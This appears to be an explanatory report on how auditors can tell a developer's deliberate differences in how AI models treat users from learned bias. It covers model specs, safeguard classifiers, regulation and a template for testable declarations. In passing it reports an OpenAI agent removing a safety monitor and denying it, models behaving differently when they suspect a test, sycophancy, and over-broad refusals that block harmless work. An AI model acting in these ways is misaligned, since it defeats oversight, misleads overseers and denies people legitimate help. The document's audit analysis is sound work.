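# Telling designed differences from learned bias in audits of AI models

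## Why a measured difference does not reveal its cause

AI models do not treat every user or request alike. A difference in treatment is a measurable gap in how a model responds to two users or requests that are alike except in one named respect. If the developer decided on the gap, publicly or not, it is a designed difference. For example, a developer may decide that teenagers should get a more cautious chatbot than adults, or that a model should not write attack software for strangers. A learned bias is a gap that nobody decided on and that arose from training data or training methods, often because the model absorbed regularities in its training text that its developers may never have noticed. Evaluators look for both with audits, in which they send a model many requests and compare the answers, but the two can look exactly the same in those answers.

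In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) asked six models how to quit smoking, along with three other questions about quitting. They asked in the voices of twelve invented users, five times each. One user was a 16-year-old who had moved from vaping to cigarettes, and another was a 40-year-old office manager who had smoked a pack a day for 15 years. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 named prescription medicines in 22% of its answers to 16-year-olds and 88% of its answers to 40-year-olds, across the four questions and the three users of each age.

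Several mechanisms could produce that gap. OpenAI might have trained the model to follow a refusal rule about minors and prescription drugs. A safeguard classifier, a separate program that flags requests and may block them or send them to another model, might react when a minor asks about treatment. The user might belong to a user tier, a class of users who get different access or behaviour, in this case based on age. The business that runs the chatbot might have written a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's text, telling the model to refer young people to a doctor. Or the model might reproduce its training data, if advice written for teenagers mentions school nurses and advice for adults mentions varenicline.

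Yousefi and colleagues accessed the models through the API, the interface for programmers, without a system prompt, so neither a business's instructions nor the age setting of a consumer account can explain the result. A trained rule, a classifier and the training data remain possible causes, and the researchers leave the question open. They also warn that their invented users differ in smoking history as well as age, so even calling the difference an "age gap" assumes an effect of age that the experiment did not isolate.

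More data of the same kind would do little to reveal the cause of a measured difference. A 2020 *Nature* article by Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, gives the example of records on who obtained a work visa. The records could look identical whether or not religion affected the decisions, so a modeller also needs experiments and expert knowledge. Paired prompts, two requests identical except for one feature, are one such experiment. They show which feature of the request changes the answer, but not why it does or whether anyone wanted it to.

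### The layers of a deployed system

What a user meets as one chatbot is a stack of parts, and a difference can enter at any of them.

The earliest possible source of a difference is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) estimated how much of a model's bias comes from this stage by swapping instruction data between two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They trained each model on its own set of example instructions and on the other's, repeating each run with three random seeds, and scored the results on 32 cognitive biases, such as changing one's choice when the same option is worded differently. Models with the same pretrained base had more similar biases than models that shared only the instruction data. These models are small by current standards, and most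 of the biases concern reasoning rather than the treatment of users, so the result is a reason to suspect pretraining but does not prove that it is the cause in any particular case.

The next stage is post-training, in which the developer teaches the model to behave as an assistant. Most refusal rules enter the model at this stage, but so do unintended behaviors. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) compares models before and after post-training on their tendency to follow misleading cues, such as an answer the user suggests. Before post-training, the models almost never followed the cues. Afterwards, the internal pattern behind the tendency was three to five times as strong. This is hard to reconcile with the swap experiment if a single stage of training is responsible, though both studies find some trace in the pretrained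 model that later training alters.

Post-training can also give rules a form that nobody intended. Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5.2 4,900 harmless unfinished sentences about social groups, in English and in Swahili. The model refused 169 of them in English, including 104 about race or ethnicity, and none in Swahili. Somebody at OpenAI presumably wanted the model to be careful about race, but it is hard to believe that anybody wanted this only in English. Zhang and colleagues suspect that English wording triggers the refusals, but they could not observe the mechanism.

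A system prompt can create or close a gap in how a model responds to different users. GPT-5.5 named prescription drugs at different rates depending on the user's age. When Yousefi and colleagues added a short system prompt telling it to give every user the same core medical facts, the gap between the highest and lowest rates fell from 67 percentage points to 5. That result would be useful to a company running a quit-smoking service, but it does not identify the original cause. A direct instruction might override either a default that OpenAI taught on purpose or a habit the model picked up by itself.

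A measured difference can come from classifiers and routing outside the model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes how these work for two Claude models. Classifiers check each request and everything else the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, so material the user never typed can trigger them. Depending on the subject, the system blocks a flagged request or passes it to a less capable model. Anthropic is also adding "account trust signals" to these safeguards. After a switch, the conversation stays with the less capable model until the user changes it back, so one flagged question can change which model answers later ones. On the API, the switch happens only if the customer has configured it, so API tests do not show how the app behaves.

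The outermost layer that can cause a difference is the user's account. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the company estimates whether users are under 18 from signals such as the general topics they discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT and the age of their account, and moves likely minors into a version called ChatGPT for Teens. The estimate can change over time, and an adult mistaken for a minor has to verify their age to leave that version. Two adults could therefore type identical words and get different answers because they use ChatGPT at different times of day.

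A finding about "the model" often holds only for one configuration of it. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that the same model can behave differently depending on the language of the request and on whether the tester runs the published weights or uses the API. The paper adds that audits counting only refusals miss models that answer every request but slant the answers, so finding no difference in refusal rates can also be misleading.

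### Intended, declared, justified

Arguments about gaps like the one in smoking advice tend to treat three questions as one: whether the developer intended the difference, whether the developer declared it, and whether it is justified. Each requires a different kind of evidence, and answering one does not answer the others.

Whether a difference was intended depends on what people decided, so the evidence is in design documents, training instructions, configuration files and staff testimony. The additional safeguards for teenagers on ChatGPT are clearly intended, because OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says the company wants teenagers to have them. When the system mistakes an adult for a teenager, it also restricts that adult, which OpenAI did not set out to do. This restriction is spillover, an effect of a designed difference on users or requests it was not meant to reach.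 Developers sometimes accept spillover knowingly. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes that model's blocking safeguards as "intentionally broad" and acknowledges false positives.

A declaration is a dated written statement of a designed difference, made before the audit and specific enough to test. The date matters because a developer who learns of an embarrassing gap could otherwise say it was policy. A developer can also declare a difference without showing it to users when it affects them. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic made one Fable 5 restriction visible only after AI researchers complained.

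In the smoking study, Yousefi and colleagues conclude that naming prescription quitting drugs less often to a 16-year-old is partly defensible, though a good answer could still name them and explain why they are not the first choice. US regulators have not approved these drugs for adolescents. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which issues the relevant guidance, finds too little evidence to judge treatment at that age, which is weaker than advising against it. The study's automatic scoring could not distinguish a recommendation from a warning. This gap may therefore have a reasonable medical justification, even if nobody intended it. The study also found a gap that has no such justification. In five of the six models, users who claimed medical expertise received fewer basic facts than novices. Claude Sonnet gave novices an average of 4.17 of seven core facts and experts 2.74, although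 the guidance is the same for both.

### The five findings

*Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) adopts a definition of an audit as a systematic evaluation of the claims, expectations or standards that apply to an AI system. A declaration is such a claim, and testing a model against one can end in five ways. In the table, "trigger" means the feature of a user or request that should switch on a designed difference, such as an unverified account.

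| Finding | What the auditor has established |
|---|---|
| Declared and as described | A declaration covers the difference, and its trigger, size and reach match the text. |
| Declared but wider or stronger than described | A declaration exists, but the difference reaches other users or requests, or is larger than the text allows. |
| Deliberate but undeclared | Evidence shows that the developer decided on the difference, and no declaration covers it. |
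| Learned | Evidence shows that the difference arose from training data or methods and that nobody decided on it. |
| Undetermined | The difference is real and undeclared, and the evidence does not show whether anybody decided on it. |

If a declaration is precise enough, an auditor can reach either of the "declared" findings from outputs alone, by comparing the model's behaviour with the declaration. A match does not prove that the declared rule causes the behaviour, because the model might have avoided the subject anyway. Nobody would discover this unless the developer withdrew the rule and the gap remained. If a difference exceeds what was declared, the excess needs a separate explanation, so one measured gap may lead to two findings.

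Auditors can rarely tell from outputs alone whether a difference was deliberate but undeclared or learned. Diakopoulos treats the ability to send inputs and observe outputs as the minimum for an audit, which can be extended with access to the model's parameters, training procedures, source code and training data. A developer's silence is no evidence that a difference was learned, so an auditor who finds an undeclared difference still needs to establish its cause before calling it bias.

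Even after careful work, outsiders will often have to report the cause of a difference as undetermined. The security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with published weights, to write code for various imaginary clients. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the code had security vulnerabilities in 19% of cases at baseline and severe ones in 27.2% when the client was an industrial control system in Tibet. For the Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, the model refused to write code 45% of the time. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights, which ruled out outside filters and account settings, so the cause had to lie in training or in how the model reacted to the client's description. The tests did not show whether DeepSeek intended the difference. CrowdStrike guesses that DeepSeek trained the model to respect Chinese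 political rules and got the insecure code by accident, but says it lacks the information to know. The same caution applies to newer results, such as the finding in *Framing the Narrative* (2026) that Claude Haiku 5.5 declined questions more often when the user's profile suggested a conservative.

### A chosen target and an unchosen gap: the 2019 health-care algorithm

The best-documented case of a deliberate decision with an effect nobody decided on predates chatbots. US health systems used a commercial algorithm to pick patients with complex needs for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, October 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital, and found that equally sick Black and White patients were getting different scores. Patients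 above the 97th percentile of risk were automatically identified for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%.

The manufacturer had excluded race from the algorithm's inputs. The problem was that the algorithm predicted how much a patient would cost in the coming year, as a stand-in for how much care the patient would need. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, which the researchers attribute to barriers to access and to patients' dealings with doctors. An algorithm that predicts cost accurately will therefore rate Black patients as healthier than they are.

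The model did predict cost accurately. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, which is nearly even. If the manufacturer had declared that the system ranks patients by expected cost, an auditor checking that statement would have found it "declared and as described". The racial gap in health at a given score would have needed a separate finding of "learned", because the manufacturer chose the target but the gap came from past patterns of spending. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, write that the model was "competently predicting the wrong thing". They want audits to ask who chose the objective and why, which is the question of justification and can't be answered by an accuracy test.

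The size of the effect depends on the remedy. In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the threshold for automatic selection with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu attribute that rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, which overstates the effect of changing the target. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new versions of the algorithm, the Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% with total cost as the target and 26.7% with chronic conditions.

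The researchers could trace the gap to its source because they had the algorithm's inputs, outputs and objective. Without such access, they wrote, outsiders "can only guess" at the mechanism. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients, and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the patients, the other inputs and the training process the same. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This is about as direct a test of cause as an auditor could run, and running it on that scale required the manufacturer's cooperation.

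## What developers declare today, and how closely models follow it

An auditor who finds a difference in treatment can check whether the developer described it in advance. The fullest descriptions are specifications, or specs, in which developers publish how their models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), one purpose of the company's spec is to help people "tell whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". This is close to what an auditor wants to know, but the Model Spec explains only some differences, and most developers publish nothing comparable.

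### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec ranks instructions by who gave them, in an order called the chain of command. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of the business that builds on the model, then the user's. Businesses and users cannot override the hard rules, most of which forbid help with catastrophic harm, physical danger or lawbreaking, but they can override the remaining rules, called defaults. Some defaults, such as tone, may change in response to a hint, while others, including truthfulness and objectivity, should change only when somebody explicitly asks.

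One of the more testable statements in OpenAI's Model Spec distinguishes hints from explicit requests. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but that it should not infer that preference "merely from what it thinks they want to hear". An auditor could ask the same question about rent control with no background, with a mention that the user volunteers for a left-wing party, and with an explicit request for the left-wing case. A slant is a designed difference if the user explicitly requested it, but contradicts the spec if the user only mentioned volunteering. The auditor would still have to choose a measure of slant.

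Some of the spec's worked examples are testable too. In one, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should supply the plan, and dwelling on whether the company is ethically justified violates the spec. Here OpenAI has declared that there should be no difference in treatment, and an auditor could check this by comparing the tobacco plan with a plan for a bakery.

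The under-18 principles, which OpenAI added in December 2025, are harder to interpret. OpenAI describes them as "additional safeguards for users under 18", on top of the hard rules. This description specifies the age group but not which answers should change or by how much. In the smoking study, GPT-5.5 mentioned prescription medicines far less often to 16-year-olds than to 40-year-olds. Leaving them out could be one of the additional safeguards or a failure to inform a teenager who is trying to quit, and OpenAI's description is consistent with both.

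On 29 October 2026 OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a reorganisation around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The chain of command now sits in the section on faithfulness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the ranking "fundamentally unchanged". However, the rule on controlling and communicating side effects dropped from a hard rule to one that users can explicitly override. An agent that rearranges a user's files while doing something else might therefore have broken the old spec but complied with the new one. Mowshowitz also consulted Claude Opus and reports its assessment that nothing changes in practice, because users could already permit most of this.

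Newsroom America's summary of the revision lists no change to the under-18 principles. This is weak evidence that they were kept, so anyone auditing the treatment of teenagers should compare the dated versions directly.

Two other changes matter more for audits. OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance so that style can adapt to what people prefer, and it added a section on how past conversations, memories and other context should shape the model's understanding of the user. In Mowshowitz's reading of that section, the model should adjust to the information it has about a user without overgeneralising, and should use that information silently or naturally where it can. Two users can now get different answers by design because the model has different information about them, and they may not notice. If an audit found that GPT gives women simpler explanations than men, readers could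 cite the spec either to defend this as adapting to preferences or to criticise it as overgeneralising.

Under the new version, the model should also treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task shows signs of being a simulation or an evaluation, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. Behaving differently in apparent tests would undermine audits. An auditor can check for this by giving an agent the same task twice, once with signs of a test and once without.

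OpenAI says the spec describes the model and not the whole product, so it leaves out much of what the surrounding layers do, including monitoring and policy enforcement. This limits what an auditor can conclude from the spec, because a difference in behavior caused by a safeguard classifier may be deliberate and still not appear there.

It is also hard to interpret what the spec leaves out. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that the spec is not a complete account of "every internal policy distinction", so a refusal that matches nothing in the text may follow a rule that OpenAI chose not to publish. OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec* had described an earlier version as "fully covering all the reasons" for which OpenAI wanted its models to refuse requests. If that were still true, such a refusal would be good evidence that nobody had intended it.

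Timing also complicates the comparison, because OpenAI usually writes the spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of the present. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models fall short of the spec. Training may lag behind the text, inadvertently teach the wrong behaviour, or never cover the situation in question. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. Only the lag is likely to disappear on its own, so an auditor who finds a mismatch soon after a revision should test again later. The October version is still in that period, and Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI said its models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

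### Constitutions, system cards, usage policies and system prompts

Anthropic calls its spec for Claude a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Alan Chan gives the example of its statement that Claude should avoid "drastic, catastrophic, or irreversible actions". This implies that Claude should be more reluctant to delete the only copy of a database than to delete one with a backup. An auditor could test that pair because whether an action is reversible, unlike whether it is "drastic", is usually a matter of fact. The statement doesn't specify how much more reluctant Claude should be, so a test could show that Claude ignores it but not that Claude takes it too far.

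Developers publish system cards with their models to report on tests, risks and safeguards. Most of the content is results, but some covers who gets access to what. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for one of its Gemini 4 models, has a section headed "Trusted Access". Programmes of this kind give approved users capabilities that a developer withholds from others. An auditor needs one account inside the programme and another outside it to test this difference, and ordinary API access does not provide both.

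System cards can also show whether a model follows its spec, though Chan finds the coverage patchy. The GPT-5 card includes tests of whether the model respects the ranking of instructions. The card for GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, discusses "data-destructive actions" but does not clearly include a test of whether the model stays within the scope the user agreed to, for example by pausing for approval.

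Usage policies govern customers, and OpenAI's set out "how people should use the API and ChatGPT". An auditor can't predict an output just from knowing that a use is banned, because the model might refuse, a classifier might block the request, or OpenAI might close the account later. The policies still matter to an audit because, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025), they take precedence over the Model Spec where the two conflict. An auditor who finds a refusal that the spec doesn't explain should read the usage policies before reporting it as undeclared.

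Published system prompts are easier to test, since an auditor can run them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that Anthropic publishes prompts for Claude and logs the changes, but that the updates "do NOT apply to the Anthropic API". Anthropic has therefore declared a difference in how it sets up Claude for people who use the app and programmers who use the API. An auditor could send the same questions through the API with and without the published prompt to estimate how much it changes the answers. This would only approximate the app, because the programmer Simon Willison reported that the published prompt leaves out the descriptions of tools available to the model.

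xAI regularly publishes the full system prompts of its Grok products, but a published prompt is not necessarily the one in use. Chan attributes Grok's antisemitic comments of July 2025 to an unauthorised change to its system prompt.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no published system prompts for the frontier systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. This makes it hard to verify OpenAI's commitment never to use system messages to "intentionally compromise objectivity" in its own products, such as ChatGPT. An auditor could measure a slant in ChatGPT's answers, but would struggle to show that a system message caused it or that OpenAI intended it, because the system messages and the evidence of intent are private.

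### Who else publishes a spec

In the first half of 2026, Chan counted only OpenAI and Anthropic as publishers of model specs. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no detailed spec from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, or from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Chan considers Google DeepMind's rules for Sparrow, an early chatbot, arguably a spec, but it is unclear whether they apply to the company's current models.

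Microsoft joined them on 14 September 2026, when it opened a six-week consultation on a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a 37-page document for its own MAI models, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Like OpenAI, Microsoft ranks instructions, putting the code first, then the policies of the business deploying the model, then the user's preferences. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, considers some of the code's statements specific enough to test. One requires an agent working on its own to have an agreed stopping condition and to get fresh authorisation before continuing past it. An auditor could test this by giving an agent a task with a clear stopping point and an obvious reason to carry on.

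Microsoft, however, is not yet using the document to train its models, so auditors would learn little about its training from a failed test. A model that complies today does so for some other reason. The company plans a revised version towards the end of the year to guide development from 2027.

The code covers MAI models wherever businesses deploy them, but not other companies' models that Microsoft uses or hosts. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, includes an MAI model, and as Hennis points out, the code covers that model but not the product around it. An auditor who finds that Copilot treats two users differently has to identify which model answered each of them before looking for a declaration.

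### How closely models follow their specs

In March 2026, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals to measure how closely its own models follow its spec. The test scenarios are meant to cover as many of the spec's statements as possible, with a few representative examples of each. OpenAI reports broad improvement from older models to newer ones, and acknowledges that a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by more recent rules. A few examples per statement can reveal a rule that a model generally ignores, but they are too few to show that it follows the rule for some users and not for others.

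Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues carried out a broader outside audit in *SpecEval* (2025). Their software splits a spec into statements, generates prompts to test each one, and has a model judge whether the answers comply. They tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements and found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent across developers.

SpecEval mainly checks whether a developer's spec, its models' answers, and the verdicts of its own models acting as judges agree. Because the judges are its own models, the developer can't easily dismiss a poor result as an outsider's misreading. A good result is weaker evidence, because a judge from the same company may share the blind spots of the model it is judging. The meaning of a score also depends on the spec used, since a low score against rules a developer hasn't adopted isn't a broken promise. SpecEval counts Google among the companies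 with detailed specs, while Chan and the Future of Life Institute do not.

SpecEval also measures overall adherence, which can hide differences in how a model treats different groups. With equal numbers of conversations with adults and teenagers, a model that followed a rule in 95% of those with adults and 75% of those with teenagers would score 85%. A model that followed the rule 85% of the time with each group would get the same score. An auditor needs paired prompts to find the difference.

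Low adherence may stem from flaws in the spec as well as in the model. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (October 2025), Jifan Zhang, Henry Sleight and colleagues generated over 300,000 queries that forced models to choose between two legitimate values, then looked for those on which models from different companies gave sharply different answers. On these queries, OpenAI's models violated the company's own spec 5 to 13 times more often. The researchers found that some principles within specs contradict each other and others are open to several interpretations. AI judges agreed only moderately on whether answers complied with the spec.

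The researchers built the queries to be difficult, so these figures do not describe ordinary use. Difficulty could also produce both the disagreement and the violations, so the ratio shows where problems concentrate but does not prove that poor wording causes them. The disagreement among judges is more informative. OpenAI says a reader of the spec should be able to write an answer "that another reader recognizes as clearly inside or outside the lines", while allowing for judgement calls at the margins. The stress test concentrated on the margins, where judges reading the spec often disagreed. The test predates both the under-18 principles and the October 2026 version of the spec. That version may not have helped much, since Mowshowitz complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and give no guidance in the difficult cases.

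An ambiguous spec can be a bigger problem for an auditor than a low adherence score. Suppose a model explains how to handle a dangerous chemical to a user who claims to be a chemist, but refuses a user who mentions no occupation. The spec includes a principle of assuming good intentions, which would entitle both users to an answer, and a principle of avoiding facilitating harm, which could justify helping only the user who claims to be a chemist. If the spec doesn't establish which principle takes priority, one auditor could report the difference as "declared and as described" and another as "declared but wider or stronger than described". Further testing would not resolve the dispute, because the auditors already agree about what the model did. The developer could clarify which reading it meant, but a clarification made after the audit would not count as a declaration.

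### Chan's proposals for reporting adherence

Chan, a researcher at GovAI, wants developers to publish evidence that their models follow their specs, alongside the specs themselves. For every behaviour in a spec, developers would report a test in the system card or explain why there isn't one. After release, they would regularly publish results from real use while protecting users' privacy. For each serious violation, they would describe what happened, how severe it was, how they investigated it, what they did about it, and what they changed to prevent another.

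He proposes that they compile these incidents and link each statement in a spec to the occasions when a model broke it. Some incidents are already public. As Constantin notes, OpenAI disclosed a week before the October revision that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. A linked record would help outsiders judge whether such an incident was isolated or part of a pattern.

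Chan also proposes that developers describe how they keep a model in line with its spec, for example by naming an employee responsible for adherence or explaining at a high level how the spec shapes the training data. Developers could use hardware-signed attestation, a cryptographic check that would let outsiders confirm that the published system prompt is the one in use. This kind of evidence would be particularly useful for tracing differences, because a record that training data was written to implement a particular rule is evidence that the developer chose the behavior deliberately.

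The proposals would still leave gaps for an auditor. Chan asks for results by sub-behaviour, such as a separate score for "Do not lie" within "Be honest and transparent", but not by type of user. Even full adherence reports could therefore miss a model that is honest with experts and evasive with novices. He also concedes that a score of 95% may mean little on its own, that different developers' tests may not be comparable, and that outsiders would have difficulty verifying the results. Companies may consider the most informative details, such as how they generate training data, too commercially sensitive to publish. A developer is also unlikely to declare an objectionable rule, so high adherence to a spec doesn't show that no such rule exists.

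His most serious worry is that reporting could make specs worse. A developer that has to publish its failures has a reason to omit commitments it expects its models to break, or to word them vaguely. It could replace "refuse requests for X from unverified accounts" with "take appropriate care with X", which a model can almost never be shown to have broken. Chan replies that developers might still work on the difficult behaviours internally and announce them once they succeed. This would protect the models' quality, but until the announcement, outsiders would be auditing differences that the developer intends but has not declared.

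A spec can also lose testable statements without any such pressure, as happened in the October 2026 revision. When OpenAI retired its style guidance, it removed instructions that an auditor could have checked. Its stated aim was to have models exercise good judgement where instructions run out, and nothing suggests that it was avoiding scrutiny, but the loss to auditors is the same whatever the motive. Relying on a model's judgement and publishing testable statements are both reasonable aims, but they conflict, because the more a developer relies on the model's judgement, the less it can say in advance about how two users' answers should differ.

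### What developers have to disclose

In the European Union, some developers have to share their specs with a regulator. Signing a voluntary code of practice is one way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. According to Chan, Measure 7.1 of the code's safety and security chapter requires developers to submit their specs to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. The encyclopaedia article *Model specification (artificial intelligence)* lists what a submission should contain: the principles the model should follow, how it ranks principles and instructions, the topics on which it should refuse, and the system prompt. The chapter covers only models that pose systemic risk, from an estimated 5 to 15 companies worldwide. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all signed.

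Outside auditors could settle many of the cases they now have to leave undetermined if they had a model's system prompt and a list of the topics on which it should refuse. Developers send both to the AI Office, but the measure doesn't require them to publish either. Google and xAI can therefore meet the requirement without publishing a spec. Full enforcement of the underlying duties was due to begin on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million.

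The duty to report adherence is narrower than the duty to submit a spec. On Chan's reading, developers may have to document their tests, safeguards and serious incidents for behaviours connected with a systemic risk, such as manipulating users, but probably not for the rest of the spec. Most of the differences this report covers, such as a model giving experts fewer basic facts than novices, would fall outside the duty.

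The United States regulates disclosure through government purchasing. An executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025 requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and "transparent about ideological judgments". Another clause, which covers designed differences but not learned bias, directs developers not to intentionally encode partisan judgments in a model unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

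The Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing rules for federal agencies, followed the order with guidance in December 2025 on what agencies can request from vendors, including information about "actions undertaken that would impact the factuality and grounding of LLM outputs". Chan thinks this could plausibly include the steps a developer takes to make its models follow the parts of its spec on truthfulness. An agency could use the guidance to ask a vendor why its model declines more questions from conservatives than from liberals. The guidance covers only truthfulness and ideological neutrality, so it gives the agency no similar basis for asking why the model is more cautious with teenagers than with adults.

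## How to write a declaration that an auditor can test

A testable declaration should have one entry for each designed difference. Each entry should be precise enough that two auditors working separately would run much the same test and agree on whether the model passed. OpenAI's promise of "additional safeguards" for users under 18 doesn't meet this standard, because it declares a difference but includes nothing an auditor can measure.

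The closest published examples concern computer security. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains how security professionals can apply for help that Claude withholds from other users, and OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Daybreak. Both are much more specific than a typical spec, but an auditor would still have to guess several things.

### The fields of an entry

An entry has ten fields, beginning with the trigger. Approval alone is often not enough to change how a model treats a user. On Anthropic's enterprise and API plans, an administrator must also assign the access to a role or workspace, and Daybreak stays off by default even for approved organisations. An auditor comparing an approved account with an ordinary one might find no difference and wrongly conclude that the rule had failed. The trigger should also define which kinds of request it covers. An earlier help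 page, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, separated work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, from "high risk dual use" work, such as exploiting vulnerabilities. Verified defenders could apply to unlock only the dual-use work.

The entry should then name the two groups to compare, because one trigger can allow several comparisons. Anthropic has three tiers of approved access, so an auditor could compare an unverified account with each of them and get three different gaps.

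The next field gives the direction of the difference, its expected size and a tolerance. Daybreak's table gives only a direction, "reduced refusals", which a fall from 90% to 89% would satisfy. The expected size should include the rate for each group, not just the gap between them. A gap of 60 percentage points could mean that the model helps 3% of unverified users and 63% of verified ones, which leaves many defenders without help. It could also mean 30% and 90%, which lets through much of what the rule should stop. The tolerance is how far a result may differ from the expected size before the auditor reports a mismatch. It has to exceed the random error of the test, or accurate declarations will fail by chance.

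If a declaration names the layer that implements the difference, the auditor knows where to test. For example, running the model without its classifier removes the classifier's effect but not a trained refusal.

An entry also needs to state which products, languages and dates it covers. With Daybreak Blue, the lower of OpenAI's two approved tiers, GPT-6 Sol refuses less than usual, but GPT-6.2 Sol keeps its standard safeguards. An auditor who found that the tier reduced refusals in GPT-6 Sol but not in GPT-6.2 Sol would have confirmed OpenAI's table. The entry needs to include languages because developers can easily overlook them. GPT-5.2 suggests this, since it gave refusals in English that it did not give in Swahili.

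Whether users are told about the difference affects the audit as well as the users. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, about new configuration options for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when programmers save or share code. The reply was an error message that cited restrictions on cyber content and linked to the form for requesting an adjustment. Helton could see which rule had interfered and complain about it. If Claude had given a worse answer without comment, the likely false positive would have looked like an ordinary bad answer.

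Stating the purpose of a designed difference lets readers judge whether it is justified. It also limits what the entry can later be used to excuse. For example, a rule meant to keep attack code from strangers cannot explain worse answers to tax questions.

Another field lists features that the difference must not depend on, such as a user's nationality. An auditor can test this by comparing unverified accounts with one another. The auditor also needs to check who can get verified. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical government-issued photo ID and may ask for a live selfie, and it does not offer the programme on its free plan. People without identity documents or a paid plan cannot become verified, so the rule could burden some groups more than others even if it treated every unverified account alike.

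The highest acceptable spillover is the maximum rate at which the rule may affect requests it was not meant to reach. Anthropic warns approved users that they may still encounter blocks on permitted work, but any number of blocks would be consistent with that warning. Developers can estimate such rates. Willison, for example, quotes Anthropic's figure for the hidden limit in Claude Fable 5, about 0.03% of traffic.

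The last field gives a version and a responsible person. The auditor needs the version that applied on the day of the test, and these rules change quickly. In October 2026 Anthropic replaced a single level of access with three. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, an earlier version of the Daybreak page, has a different set of tiers built around GPT-5.5. The Daybreak page carried the notice "Updated: 36 minutes ago", which does not give a date for a saved copy. The responsible person answers questions about the entry and approves changes to it.

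### A worked entry and a weak one

Suppose a developer decides not to give unverified accounts detailed help with writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software vulnerability. The rule in the entry below resembles Anthropic's, but the developer and the numbers are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The account has no active security verification, and the request asks for working exploit code, or steps detailed enough to produce it, for a specific vulnerability. A published grading guide defines "detailed". |
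| Who is compared with whom | The same request from an unverified account and from a verified account with its access switched on. |
| Direction and size | Unverified accounts get detailed help with 3% of test requests (tolerance: 3 points either way). Verified accounts get it with 90% (tolerance: 6 points either way). |
| Layer | A safeguard classifier blocks the answer. The model and its system prompt are the same for both accounts. |
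| Products, languages and dates | Chat app, coding agent and API, on the current main model; all supported languages; 1 February to 31 July 2027. |
| Notice | The user sees a message that names the rule and links to the verification page. |
| Purpose | To keep working attack code from people whose identity and intentions the developer has not checked, while leaving defensive work alone. |
| Must not vary with | Name, nationality, gender, religion, political views or language. Among unverified accounts, block rates may differ by at most 3 points across these features. |
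| Highest acceptable spillover | The classifier blocks at most 1% of requests from unverified accounts for code review, patching or sorting security alerts. Requests outside security are unaffected. |
| Version and responsible person | Version 1.0, 15 January 2027; head of cyber safeguards. |

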